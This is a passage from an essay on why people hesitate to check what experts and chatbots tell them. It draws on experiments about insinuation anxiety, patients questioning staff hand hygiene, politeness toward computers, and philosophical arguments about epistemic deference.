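*How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier* reaches a compatible view by looking at listeners' reasons for rejecting a claim. Rejection can insult the speaker when the listener thinks them incompetent or insincere, but it need not when the listener has other grounds. By that standard, the patient who remembers her injection has done nothing offensive. Someone who thinks the doctor is inventing a need for boosters to make money has at least made a serious accusation, whether or not it is true.

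Checking is milder still, because a person can check a claim without rejecting it. Hinchman's speaker asks for no more than a reason to believe. The patient in the worked example went further and thought the doctor was very probably right, but checking her record was still worthwhile. Hinchman also holds that someone who tells you something can become answerable to you for it, for instance if a third person challenges you. You may then ask for the speaker's reasons, and a speaker who has none is open to criticism.

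This reply settles only what the doctor is entitled to resent. What the doctor will actually resent is a separate question, because the doctor sees the patient take out her phone without knowing why.

### What a check gives away

How insulting a check looks depends on what the speaker can infer from it, which depends on who else checks. Suppose that one listener in five distrusts the speaker, and that 80% of those listeners check what they hear, while only 10% of the others do.

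Out of 100 listeners, 20 distrust the speaker, and 16 of them check what she says. Of the remaining 80, 8 check. This means 16 of the 24 listeners who check distrust her. A check therefore raises the probability that a listener distrusts her from 20% to about 67%, so she has good reason to take it personally.

Suppose that checking is routine. Of 100 listeners, 20 distrust the speaker and all of them check, but so do 76 (95%) of the other 80. The probability that a listener who checks distrusts her is then 20/96, or about 21%, barely more than the 20% for all listeners. She learns almost nothing about whether a listener trusts her from seeing him check, so she has little cause for offence.

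The amount of distrust is the same in both cases, but the second has four times as many checks. Distrustful listeners are eight times as likely to check as the others in the first case, but only about 1.05 times as likely in the second. When a listener checks, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds of distrust, 1 to 4, by that ratio. A ratio of 8 raises the odds to 2 to 1, while a ratio of 1.05 barely changes them.

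Checking what someone says becomes less insulting as more trusting listeners do it, even if many still don't. Suppose 20% of listeners distrust the speaker, and 80% of those check. If the share of other listeners who check rises from 10% to 40%, the probability that a listener who checks is distrustful falls from 67% to 33%.

The awkwardness of checking can sustain itself. People who trust a speaker avoid checking because it would look like distrust, and it looks like distrust because people who trust a speaker avoid it. A single listener can't change this by being braver, since the speaker will interpret the check based on what everyone else does. A rule or shared habit of checking can change it. For example, a shop assistant who holds every large banknote up to the light offends hardly anyone, but may badly offend certain customers by checking only theirs.

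A person can get some of the same protection from her own known habit of checking. If a doctor knows that a patient looks up everything anyone tells her, her checking isn't a sign that she doubts this doctor in particular. Saying "I always check dates, I'm hopeless with them" may work the same way, if the doctor believes it.

The figures are invented, and real speakers do not calculate odds. They may also notice things the example leaves out, such as a sarcastic tone or a second check right after the first. Making checks routine does not help a speaker who dislikes all checking, or one who is embarrassed because the check exposed a mistake.

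Still, the example shows how much less embarrassing checking might be if it were routine. Suppose the patient's $2 of embarrassment at the travel clinic came entirely from the rise in apparent distrust, from 20% to 67%, and was proportional to it. If checking were routine, the rise would be less than one percentage point and the embarrassment would be worth about 4 cents. Looking at her record would then cost the patient $3.04 in all, which is less than the expected benefit of $4, so she would look.

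## Do these manners stop people from checking human experts?

People sometimes take an expert's advice even though they distrust it, because refusing would be awkward. Many patients also say that fear of giving offence keeps them from questioning medical staff. But few researchers have measured checking itself. The experiments mostly record whether people turn advice down, and the surveys mostly record what patients say they would do.

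### Taking advice you distrust

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers and asked one person in each pair to choose between two lotteries played with a die, with advice from the other. Lottery A had better prizes, and nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred it. But most advisers would win a roll of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B.

In the first of six experiments, some of these advisers had to admit in writing that they stood to gain, while others had to keep quiet about it. When advisers recommended lottery B, 53% of choosers took it if the adviser kept quiet and 81% if the adviser admitted the interest. Choosers who knew about the adviser's interest trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more uncomfortable about saying no. With more valuable prizes, including a $50 voucher, disclosure raised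 that share from 36% to 82%.

These choosers could see the full list of prizes, so they had nothing left to check. People can therefore know that advice is bad and still follow it, because they would have to reject it to the adviser's face. The pattern also held in an experiment where the adviser knew about a mystery prize and the chooser did not.

Sah and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the pressure. The table shows how many choosers followed a recommendation to take the worse lottery in two of the later experiments. All the choosers knew about the adviser's interest.

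| Situation | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| **Who disclosed the interest** | |
| The adviser | 92% |
| A third party, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| A third party, and the adviser did not know | 47% |
| **Where the chooser decided** | |
| In front of the adviser | 88% |
| The same choosers, after a chance to change their minds in private | 50% |
| In private from the start | 59% |

Choosers trusted the advice about equally regardless of who disclosed the conflict of interest, so the differences probably come from how they thought the adviser would interpret a refusal. Deciding in private reduced the pressure but did not remove it. Among people who decided alone, 59% took the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one. This may be partly because the adviser would still learn their choice a few days later.

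Sah and colleagues recommend that people avoid making important decisions in front of an adviser right after hearing the advice, and that they have an impersonal way to decline it. The patient at the travel clinic could say she will book the injection online, then go home and look for her record.

### A favour or an insult?

The choosers may simply have felt bad about making the adviser lose a prize. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. Once people know what the adviser wants, turning down the advice feels like turning down a request for help. Insinuation anxiety is a different worry that refusing will suggest the adviser is biased or dishonest.

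The researchers illustrate the difference with two car sellers. A used-car dealer who needs one more sale to keep his job may get some sympathy, but buyers don't have to hide their distrust, because dealers expect it. If the seller is a close friend, turning down the car suggests the buyer thinks the friend cares more about profit than about the friendship.

Insinuation anxiety should be more likely to stop people from checking than the wish to help is. A buyer who asks a mechanic to inspect a car her friend is selling has not yet refused the friend anything, so a wish to help gives her little reason to skip the inspection. But she may still offend her friend, because the inspection suggests distrust.

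### When the doctor has something to gain

The same three researchers later measured insinuation anxiety in four experiments. In the first, 112 people recruited online imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor, played by a medical student. The doctor recommended that they join a clinical trial instead of staying on a standard drug. Some listeners also heard him say that he would get a referral fee if they joined.

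On scales from 1 to 5, the disclosure lowered average trust from 4.02 to 3.68 and raised insinuation anxiety from 2.41 to 3.13. It did not significantly change participants' stated likelihood of following the advice, which was 3.48 without the disclosure and 3.30 with it.

The researchers suggest that lower trust and greater anxiety may have cancelled each other out. Alternatively, neither may have had much effect on the decision.

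Disclosing the fee makes refusal more awkward because distrust becomes an obvious explanation for it. Without the disclosure, the doctor might assume that the patient is happy with her current drug or dislikes risk. Similarly, a rare check suggests distrust more strongly than a routine one.

In the second experiment, 785 people heard a doctor recommend either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a distant centre. He stood to earn money from whichever he recommended. The table gives the average ratings, again from 1 to 5.

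| How patients learned of the doctor's interest | Trust | Insinuation anxiety | Wish to help the doctor | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They did not learn of it | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.10 | 3.73 |
| The doctor told them | 3.41 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 3.14 |
| The doctor told them because the law required it | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 3.25 |
| The receptionist handed them a notice from the clinic's director | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.70 | 2.89 |

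Disclosure raised insinuation anxiety but lowered the wish to help, which is good evidence that they are separate motives. Anxiety was lower when the information came from the receptionist rather than the doctor, but the evidence is modest. The difference was significant compared with a legally required disclosure (p = .03) but not with an ordinary one (p = .09). Patients told by the receptionist were also the least willing to follow the advice, but they trusted it slightly less, so lower anxiety may not fully explain their reluctance.

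In the third experiment, 485 university alumni listened to a doctor who needed more patients in his clinical trial to publish the results. When he disclosed this, their insinuation anxiety rose from 1.98 to about 2.3, whether he said joining would be "helpful" or "tremendously helpful" for his career. Their wish to help him did not change. When he instead said he had nothing to gain, anxiety fell to 1.71 and trust rose.

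Even after a disclosure, average anxiety in these two larger experiments stayed below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so a typical participant leaned towards denying the worry. The experiments show that a disclosure can increase insinuation anxiety, but not that most patients feel much of it.

### A test with real money

The fourth experiment took place on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A middle-aged man in business clothes offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. He then let them swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. He earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery. The researchers had data on 253 passengers.

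When the man gave no advice, 8% of passengers chose the lottery. This rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 17% when he recommended it after mentioning that it carried some risk. But when he first said that he would get a small bonus, 42% followed his recommendation, although they trusted him less.

This is the clearest evidence that people will act on distrusted advice from someone who appears to be a professional, but it is weaker evidence that insinuation anxiety was the cause. Average anxiety was only slightly higher when the man mentioned his bonus (2.89) than when he gave advice without mentioning it (2.59), and the difference was not quite statistically significant. One of the two questions used to measure anxiety was whether passengers felt uncomfortable because they suspected bias, which is different from worrying about how a refusal would look.

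The effect was also confined to women. Disclosing the bonus raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47%, while the share of men hardly changed (32% and 29%). Women reported more insinuation anxiety and a stronger wish to help after the disclosure, so they may have taken the lottery to avoid insulting the man, to do him a favour, or both. This cost them little, since the lottery was worth only 28 cents less than the cash on average.

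In the second and third experiments, participants said a disclosure would make them less likely to follow the advice, but on the ferry a disclosure made passengers more likely to follow it. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine a conversation underestimate how uncomfortable it would be. If so, scenario studies may understate the social cost of doubting an expert. But the ferry also differed from the clinic in that little was at stake and the man was promoting a lottery, not treating an illness.

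Real patients may react less to disclosures than participants in scenarios do. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Rose and colleagues found in 2019 that disclosing doctors' financial ties to industry made patients more aware of those ties but did not change how much they said they trusted the doctors or how likely they were to attend an appointment.

### "Have you washed your hands?"

Asking a nurse whether she has washed her hands is closer to checking than turning down advice is, because the patient questions what the nurse has done without refusing anything. The question takes only a few seconds and a hospital infection can be serious, so effort is a poor explanation for why patients keep quiet.

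Twinomugisha, Isunju and colleagues (2026) surveyed 854 patients in two districts of Uganda for *Hand hygiene knowledge and practices among patients in selected health facilities*. Of these patients, 44.0% were uncomfortable asking staff to clean their hands before touching them, and 43.8% were comfortable. Among the roughly 480 patients who named something that held them back, 74.2% (about 42% of everyone surveyed) did not want to give offence, 26.7% felt shy and 12.7% were not sure that asking was necessary.

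Some patients may also think they have no need to ask. About 61% of those who answered a question about hand hygiene said staff always or mostly cleaned their hands before touching them. Yet a national survey had found staff compliance of only 17% in one of the districts and 22% in the other. The patients may have overestimated how careful staff were, or been reluctant to criticise them to an interviewer at the health facility.

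For an earlier Ugandan study, *Stakeholders' perceptions towards patients' participation in promoting hand hygiene* (2024), Buregyeya, Atusingwize and colleagues held group discussions with 42 patients and interviewed 23 health workers. Some patients feared worse than awkwardness. One participant in a men's group said staff "might even give you a wrong dose of medicine". A health worker at a private hospital said some patients wait to raise their concerns until they are leaving, when it is too late to help.

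A patient who fears bad treatment has more to lose than one who only fears embarrassment. She stays silent partly because of the doctor's power, and being more polite would not remove the risk. Surveys that count both worries as "fear of offending" cannot show which one keeps patients quiet.

### What happens when staff invite the question?

Staff can make it less rude for patients to question them by inviting them to do so. *Patients' Beliefs and Perceptions of Their Participation to Increase Healthcare Worker Compliance* (Longtin, Sax and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 194 patients in a large Swiss teaching hospital. About three quarters said they would not feel comfortable asking a nurse or a doctor to clean their hands. While 34% intended to ask a nurse, 83% said they would if a health worker explicitly invited them to. For doctors, the figure rose from 30% to 78%.

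Discomfort does not always stop people from asking, even when no one has invited them to. Although 76% of patients were uncomfortable asking a nurse, 34% intended to, so at least one in ten must have planned to ask despite the discomfort. Others had a different reason not to ask, since only 29% of patients believed that asking would help prevent infections.

These answers concern what patients thought they would do. In another survey, reported in PSQH's *Patient Empowerment Possible Tool to Raise Hand Hygiene Behaviors*, 64% of patients said they would be comfortable asking a nurse to wash their hands and 54% a doctor, but only 14% had ever asked a health worker to do so. Some of the others may never have noticed a lapse, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that 83% of patients would speak up if invited.

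A trial at a 2,200-bed hospital came closer to testing this. Some wards ran a programme to involve patients in promoting hand hygiene. *Patient and healthcare worker perception about patient participation in improving hand hygiene* (Stewardson, Farquet and colleagues, 2013) reports what patients later said they had done. On wards with the programme, 5% of patients said they had reminded a nurse, compared with 3% on other wards. For doctors, the figures were 2% on wards with the programme and 5% on the others. Neither difference was significant.

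The programme did not change staff behaviour much either. Hand hygiene improved on all wards in the trial. The improvement was larger than on the comparison wards by 3 percentage points where staff received only extra feedback, and by 4 points where patients also participated. Patient participation therefore seems to have added about one point at most.

These results don't rule out an effect of personal invitations. A nurse who says "Please ask me if I've cleaned my hands" gives clearer permission than a programme on a ward, and patients can't remind a nurse who has already washed. The programme also hadn't clearly persuaded patients that reminding staff was their job, since 31% thought they should do it, compared with 26% elsewhere. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of strategies to encourage patients* covers 28 articles published by 2013 and describes the strategies as promising overall.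 But the large rise in willingness that Longtin and colleagues found may not lead to a large rise in asking.

### Do experts really mind?

Some health workers do dislike being asked whether they have cleaned their hands. HealthDay's *Not all docs, nurses want to be asked about hand hygiene* describes a survey of 277 doctors and nurses. In it, 29% did not support patients reminding them to clean their hands, more than a third refused to wear a badge inviting the question, and 43% said they would be ashamed to admit that they had forgotten. Only 3% had been asked by a patient in the previous month, so most were imagining how they would react, with little experience of being asked.

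Most of these health workers did not reject the idea, and 67% of the staff who answered Stewardson and colleagues accepted it. Patients may therefore worry more than they need to. But a patient usually can't tell in advance whether a particular nurse will react angrily, which would make asking a mistake.

The fear looked better founded in the Ugandan interviews. Most of the health workers told Buregyeya and colleagues that a reminder would offend staff, and one compared it to a child telling his father to wash his hands before eating. A few disagreed. The head of a public health centre would welcome a reminder, but warned that some colleagues might refuse to treat the patient who gave it. Staff at a private hospital thought that paying patients had more right to ask, partly because staff would rather be briefly embarrassed than have a patient complain to management.

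Advisers outside medicine can also take offence when clients check their advice. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira ran four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 people, on how advisers react when a client also consults an AI system. Setionago (2026) reports in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* that participants in the first experiment had real experience of giving advice. In the other three, members of the public imagined working in fields such as finance, travel or nutrition.

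In all four studies, participants were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted AI. They reacted more negatively to this client than to one who had consulted another human adviser, and they rated the client as less competent and less warm. They reacted this way even when the client had used AI only for background information.

Spassova's explanation, in Monash University's *Revealed*, is that advisers consider AI much inferior to themselves and feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. If so, the offence depends partly on which second source the client consults. A patient who looks up her own vaccination record might not offend her doctor, since nobody would think she was replacing the doctor with the record.

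One of the scenarios also involved more than a check. Participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip, which the client then booked through another agent, either a person or an AI system. When the client asked them to arrange a new trip months later, participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the other agent had been an AI system. The lost sale cannot explain that difference, because the client had booked elsewhere in both versions. But it may have made participants resent the client either way, so we cannot tell from this scenario how they would react to someone who checked their advice and then took it.

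The participants responded to imagined clients. A real travel agent might feel insulted and still do the job properly, because she wants the commission or has known the client for years. The experiments make the feared reaction plausible, but they do not show how often clients who check get worse service.

Monash University quotes Spassova as saying that, for now, clients should avoid telling their advisers that they consulted AI, especially early in the relationship. That may be sensible for any one client, but if everyone hides their checks, checking will continue to look like distrust.

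## Do people feel they owe a machine the same courtesy?

People seem to show machines some courtesy, but less than they show other people. Experiments in the 1990s suggested that people are automatically polite to computers, but attempts to repeat the best-known result have mostly failed. No published study appears to have measured how uncomfortable people feel when they doubt or check a chatbot, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

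### Polite to a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people are polite to a computer that asks about itself, just as they are to a person who does. In their example, if a writer phoned to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be franker if someone else phoned.

Clifford Nass and colleagues tested the idea on 30 Stanford students in a study published in 1994. A desktop computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then set a 12-question test. It told every student that they had got eight answers right, and it praised its own teaching as it went through the answers. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Ten gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

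Students who answered on the computer they were rating rated it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on another computer. The first group's ratings also varied less. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to differ more than polite ones.

The result was striking because the program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". Reeves and Nass concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know that computers are not people. This theory is called computers as social actors. They argued that because only living creatures behaved socially for most of human history, the brain did not evolve an automatic way to treat a social machine differently. On this view, experience with computers should not weaken the effect, and a patient might hesitate to contradict a chatbot for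 the same reason she hesitates to contradict a doctor.

### Two attempts to repeat it

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts, and did not find the difference. CASA stands for "computers are social actors".

| | Same computer asked | Different computer asked |
|---|---|---|
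| Average rating, 1994 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, 2023 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, 1994 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, 2023 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.94 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. That is very large for social psychology. If the true effect is modest, an experiment that small will usually miss it, and will greatly exaggerate it when it does find it. Heyselaar's experiment could detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Its result rules out a gap close to the original one, but politeness could still have a small effect.

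Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume all their devices share data. The scores are compatible with this, since 5.7 is close to the polite rating from 1994 and well above the franker one. But comparing American students then with Dutch students now provides only weak evidence. A group answering on paper might have helped settle this, but Heyselaar left out that part of the original experiment.

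The other attempt used a robot. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 1999 paper by Nass, Moon and Carney on the same question. It lists one replication, published in 2020, and records it as failed. In that study, 107 students at a German military university spent about a minute and a half chatting with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about topics like pets and favourite colours. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet computer asked them to rate the conversation.

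Students rated Pepper's likeability at an average of 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the first. Politeness might explain why the students were slightly harsher when answering the other robot, but not why they were just as kind when answering the tablet. However, the chat was short and pleasant, so they may have had no harsh opinions to hide.

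A similar experiment with 108 people and smartphones gave a mixed result. People rated a phone about the same whether they answered on that phone or on a different one, but they rated it more harshly when they answered on their own phone.

### Is the theory wrong, or only out of date?

Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. In the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, and a computer that taught and praised was new to them. Heyselaar points out that later experiments found people socially treating technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, but not a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The pattern would be more convincing if someone had decided in advance what counted as new, since few people can have been used to chatbots in 2003.

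If novelty is the explanation, courtesy towards chatbots should fade as people get used to them, and there is some sign that it does. *How To Do Things With Prompts* compares 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a marker of politeness, such as "please", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Requests phrased as a question, such as "Can you translate this song?", also became less common. But ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, so the drop may reflect newcomers who were less polite from the start.

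Another reply is that people have learned separate manners for machines. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, base this on social scripts, which are learned routines for familiar situations such as ordering a beer. In 1994 most people had learned these scripts only from dealing with other people. They have since had years of practice with voice assistants, chatbots and other talking devices, and may now follow a machine script just as thoughtlessly. For example, someone who would never interrupt a human receptionist may interrupt an automated phone line by saying "Agent!"

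This would explain how a person can be curt with a chatbot without feeling rude. But it is hard to test, because a script for dealing with machines could contain almost anything. People may have learned to thank a chatbot and contradict it freely, or to do neither. Gambino and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that participants in the failed experiments stopped to think, recognised that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one.

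Finally, the desktop computer in these experiments could not hold a conversation, and it showed everyone the same facts and the same praise. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that the early experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while a chatbot with a memory adapts to its user over hundreds of exchanges. Students' ratings of a tutoring program after one lesson may therefore be a poor guide to how someone treats a chatbot she has talked to every day for a year.

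Still, giving machines human features has not reliably restored the courtesy. The students were no more polite to Pepper, a robot that spoke and gestured, than to a tablet. In three studies with more than 1,000 people each, survey researchers added pictures or voices to automated questionnaires and found only one significant effect on how hard people tried to make a good impression, and it was very small.

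Nobody seems to have repeated the 1994 design with a chatbot built on a large language model. Researchers could ask half the participants to rate the chatbot's answers in the same chat and the other half to rate them on a separate form. This would measure how kindly people rate a chatbot, but people who rate it kindly may still check everything it tells them.

### Disagreeing with a robot

In *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023), either a robot or a human asked 40 people awkward questions, including some designed to make them disagree. People used more indirect politeness when they disagreed with the human than with the robot. For example, someone who tells a friend "Well, it normally is" might tell a robot "No, it's earlier on Sundays."

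Lumer and colleagues say that this contradicts the theory that people apply social habits to machines mindlessly. In a later paper, Lachenmaier and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people save face even for robots. Both can be true, since people may soften a disagreement with a robot, but less than they would with a person.

A much smaller study, *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?* (Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues, 2026), compared the requests 13 German speakers made while assembling an IKEA shelf. Seven worked with a robot arm that appeared to talk, and the other six worked with each other. People gave the robot more direct commands and more stock polite requests, such as "Can you give it to me?" With human partners, they asked more questions and softened their requests in subtler ways.

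The robot may simply have needed more direction. The seven people who worked with it produced 327 requests, commands and questions, compared with 72 from the other six, although they assembled less of the shelf.

Most people do not soften their requests to AI systems. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the tone that users took in 250,000 conversations. The tone was blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning that the user typed terse commands or bare requests and did not acknowledge the replies. It was neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential (for example, "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly...") in 0.4%.

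These figures make it unlikely that most users worry much about a chatbot's feelings, but they do not show how easily users doubt its answers. People can ask bluntly and still accept whatever answer they get. Politeness does not rule out pushback, and between people it often makes pushback possible. Someone who types "Sorry, could you double-check that date?" is checking the answer politely.

No study has directly measured whether people feel they owe a chatbot courtesy. Researchers could show people the same doubtful advice from a doctor or a chatbot and ask how uncomfortable they would feel about questioning it, adapting the questions that Sah and colleagues used to measure insinuation anxiety. Until someone does this, the claim that people avoid checking chatbots out of courtesy is a guess based on how people treat each other, desktop computers and robots.

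### Why doubt may be cheaper with a machine

On the other hand, people may find it easier to doubt a chatbot than a person, because the risks of giving offence and looking foolish should both be smaller.

Several experiments suggest that people care less about making a good impression on a machine than on a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to appease and engage an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, which reports an experiment with text conversations, also challenges the idea that people behave the same way with computers as with other people.

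Whether a conversational partner is labelled human or AI can matter even when the AI is good at building closeness. Kleinert et al. (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI outdid humans at this only when people were told it was human. If people feel less close to a partner they know is a machine, they presumably have less of a relationship to protect when they disagree with it.

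Psychologists have also long argued that people reveal more about themselves to a computer than to a human interviewer, because they worry less about being judged. The evidence is mixed. In three experiments that compared a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant, participants disclosed more to the person overall. They may have done so because they hoped to be understood, rather than because they feared the machines' judgement more. Admitting something about yourself is also different from telling someone else that they are wrong, so even clear results on disclosure would be only indirect evidence about checking.

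In the tetanus example, the benefit of looking at the vaccination record exceeded the effort by only $1, so $2 of embarrassment was enough to stop the patient from checking. With a chatbot, she would still check unless doing so caused her more than $1 of embarrassment, and she may feel none if she checks in private.

A chatbot may also make it easier to check what people say. The patient could go home and ask one whether adults need a booster after four years, and the doctor would never know she had asked.

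### What an understanding manner does

People may still give more weight to a chatbot that seems to understand them. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) tested this in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* with 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. Participants made six judgements comparing populations. After each first answer, an AI system recommended the alternative they had not chosen, so its advice was right only when their first answer was wrong.

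Half the experiment used a neutral message. The other half used a somewhat longer one that acknowledged the participant's point of view, called their first answer understandable and tailored the recommendation to it. The recommendation itself was the same.

The understanding manner made people more likely to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. The odds of switching were 1.507 times as high as with the neutral message when the advice was wrong, and 1.800 times as high when it was right. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40% of people switched after a neutral message, for example, these increases would raise that to about 50% for wrong advice and about 55% for right advice.

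The difference between the two odds ratios was not significant (p = .289), so there is no good evidence that the manner helped people tell good advice from bad. The design also could not test this properly, because whether the advice was right depended on the participant's own first answer. People who start with the right answer may know more, or be more confident, than those who start with the wrong one.

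This experiment shows that an AI system's manner can influence people, but not that doubting the system has a social cost. Mizrak and colleagues suggest that people who feel understood by an AI system infer that it also knows more. A person who switches for that reason has changed her estimate of who is right, and need not feel any awkwardness. In the rule for when to check, the system's manner would have lowered p (the chance that the claim is wrong) and left s (the social cost) unchanged.

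Politeness could produce the same result, because someone who finds it rude to reject kindly worded advice would give in to both good and bad advice. The rise in both kinds of switching therefore does not help to choose between the explanations. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested does not help either, because it seemed to raise agreement with both right and wrong answers.

People's wish to save face may also have played a part, regardless of any concern for the chatbot's feelings. It is embarrassing to abandon an answer you have just given, and a message that calls the first answer understandable lets you change your mind without looking foolish. Because the friendly message combined this reassurance with a personal tone and extra length, the experiment cannot show which of these features mattered.

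Participants who thought the AI system was socially intelligent also tended to consider it authoritative and reliable. Those who knew more about AI reported checking more and being less ready to suspend their own judgement. Mizrak and colleagues measured all of this after the task, so the results do not show what caused what.

Researchers could test whether courtesy played a part by repeating the experiment and telling only half the participants that the AI system would see their final answers.

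### When other people find out

Someone who feels no awkwardness towards a chatbot may still feel some towards the people around her. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and they were right. The penalty also affected how people assessed job candidates.

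Such a penalty could discourage people from asking a colleague about a chatbot's answer, which is a very effective way to check it. Suppose an analyst is unsure of a sales figure she got from a chatbot. A colleague who knows the market could tell her in a minute whether it is right, but naming the source would reveal that she used a chatbot. If she hides the source, her colleague may assume that she looked the figure up properly and only glance at it, or she may not ask at all. This is an inference, because the experiments measured how people judge AI users and did not test whether those users avoid asking for help.

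Here, the analyst risks her standing by using the chatbot rather than by doubting it. Openly doubting it might improve her standing, since saying "I don't trust this number" sounds careful and insults nobody in the room. That could change if her manager chose the chatbot and is proud of it, because criticizing the tool may then sound like criticizing the manager.

People can also face the penalty when they check a human expert's advice with a chatbot, as the advisers' reactions in Spassova and Palmeira's experiments suggest. The patient who asks a chatbot about her booster avoids an awkward moment in the clinic, but only if she doesn't mention the chatbot at her next appointment.

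Some people may also think about the humans who made the machine. After the robot experiment in Germany, students rated how much they had thought of "the human behind the machine" during the evaluation, averaging 3.30 out of 5. They averaged 2.54 for how much they had thought that a programmer might see their ratings. A chatbot user who believes that the company's staff may read her messages could be polite for their sake, though they would have little reason to mind hearing about a mistake.

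## When is it reasonable to take a knowledgeable speaker's word?

It is reasonable to take a speaker's word when you have good grounds to think they know more about the matter than you do and no strong evidence against what they say. Such grounds are often easy to find with a doctor but harder to find with a chatbot, because several of the usual signs of expertise mean little when a speaker sounds fluent on every subject.

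### Nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only to people with years of training.

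Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Taking the word of someone who knows more can therefore be rational. The patient at the travel clinic has no evidence of her own about how quickly tetanus protection fades, but she has good evidence that the doctor has studied the subject. Hardwig thinks someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He advises patients against reading up a little on their illness and then diagnosing themselves.

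A doctor's conclusion that a patient needs a booster depends on how long protection lasts and when she last had the injection. The doctor knows much better than she does how long protection lasts, but her vaccination record is better evidence of the injection date than any medical training. She can therefore defer completely to the doctor on how long protection lasts and still have good reason to check the date.

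Hardwig says that a layperson can defer to an expert and still raise objections, as long as she lets the expert decide whether they are good ones. A patient who says "I think I had one four years ago" and then accepts the doctor's answer defers as much as Hardwig asks. He also accepts some reasons for refusing to defer, such as the expert having a stake in the matter or covering up for colleagues.

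### Should an expert's word replace your own reasons?

In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger kind of deference. If you judge, after careful thought, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out yourself, she thinks the authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

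The main argument for deferring to a knowledgeable speaker comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. As an invented illustration, suppose a doctor is right on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a patient's hunches are right on 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the doctor will be right on 36 of those and the patient on 6. If the patient always defers, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own hunch in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 75.

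Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that some policies do better than constant deference, such as deferring except when you know the expert is wrong. Suppose that in five of the disagreements the patient has stronger evidence than a hunch, such as a vaccination record, and is right in four of them. If she keeps her own view in those five cases and defers in the rest, she gets 93 right. To do this, she has to keep considering her own evidence.

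Lackey also doubts that someone who has set her own reasons aside could notice when an authority goes wrong. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and says the patient may conclude that this doctor is no authority. But the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills. Lackey asks how the patient can see the absurdity if the doctor's word has replaced that knowledge. If she can see it, she is weighing the doctor's word against other evidence.

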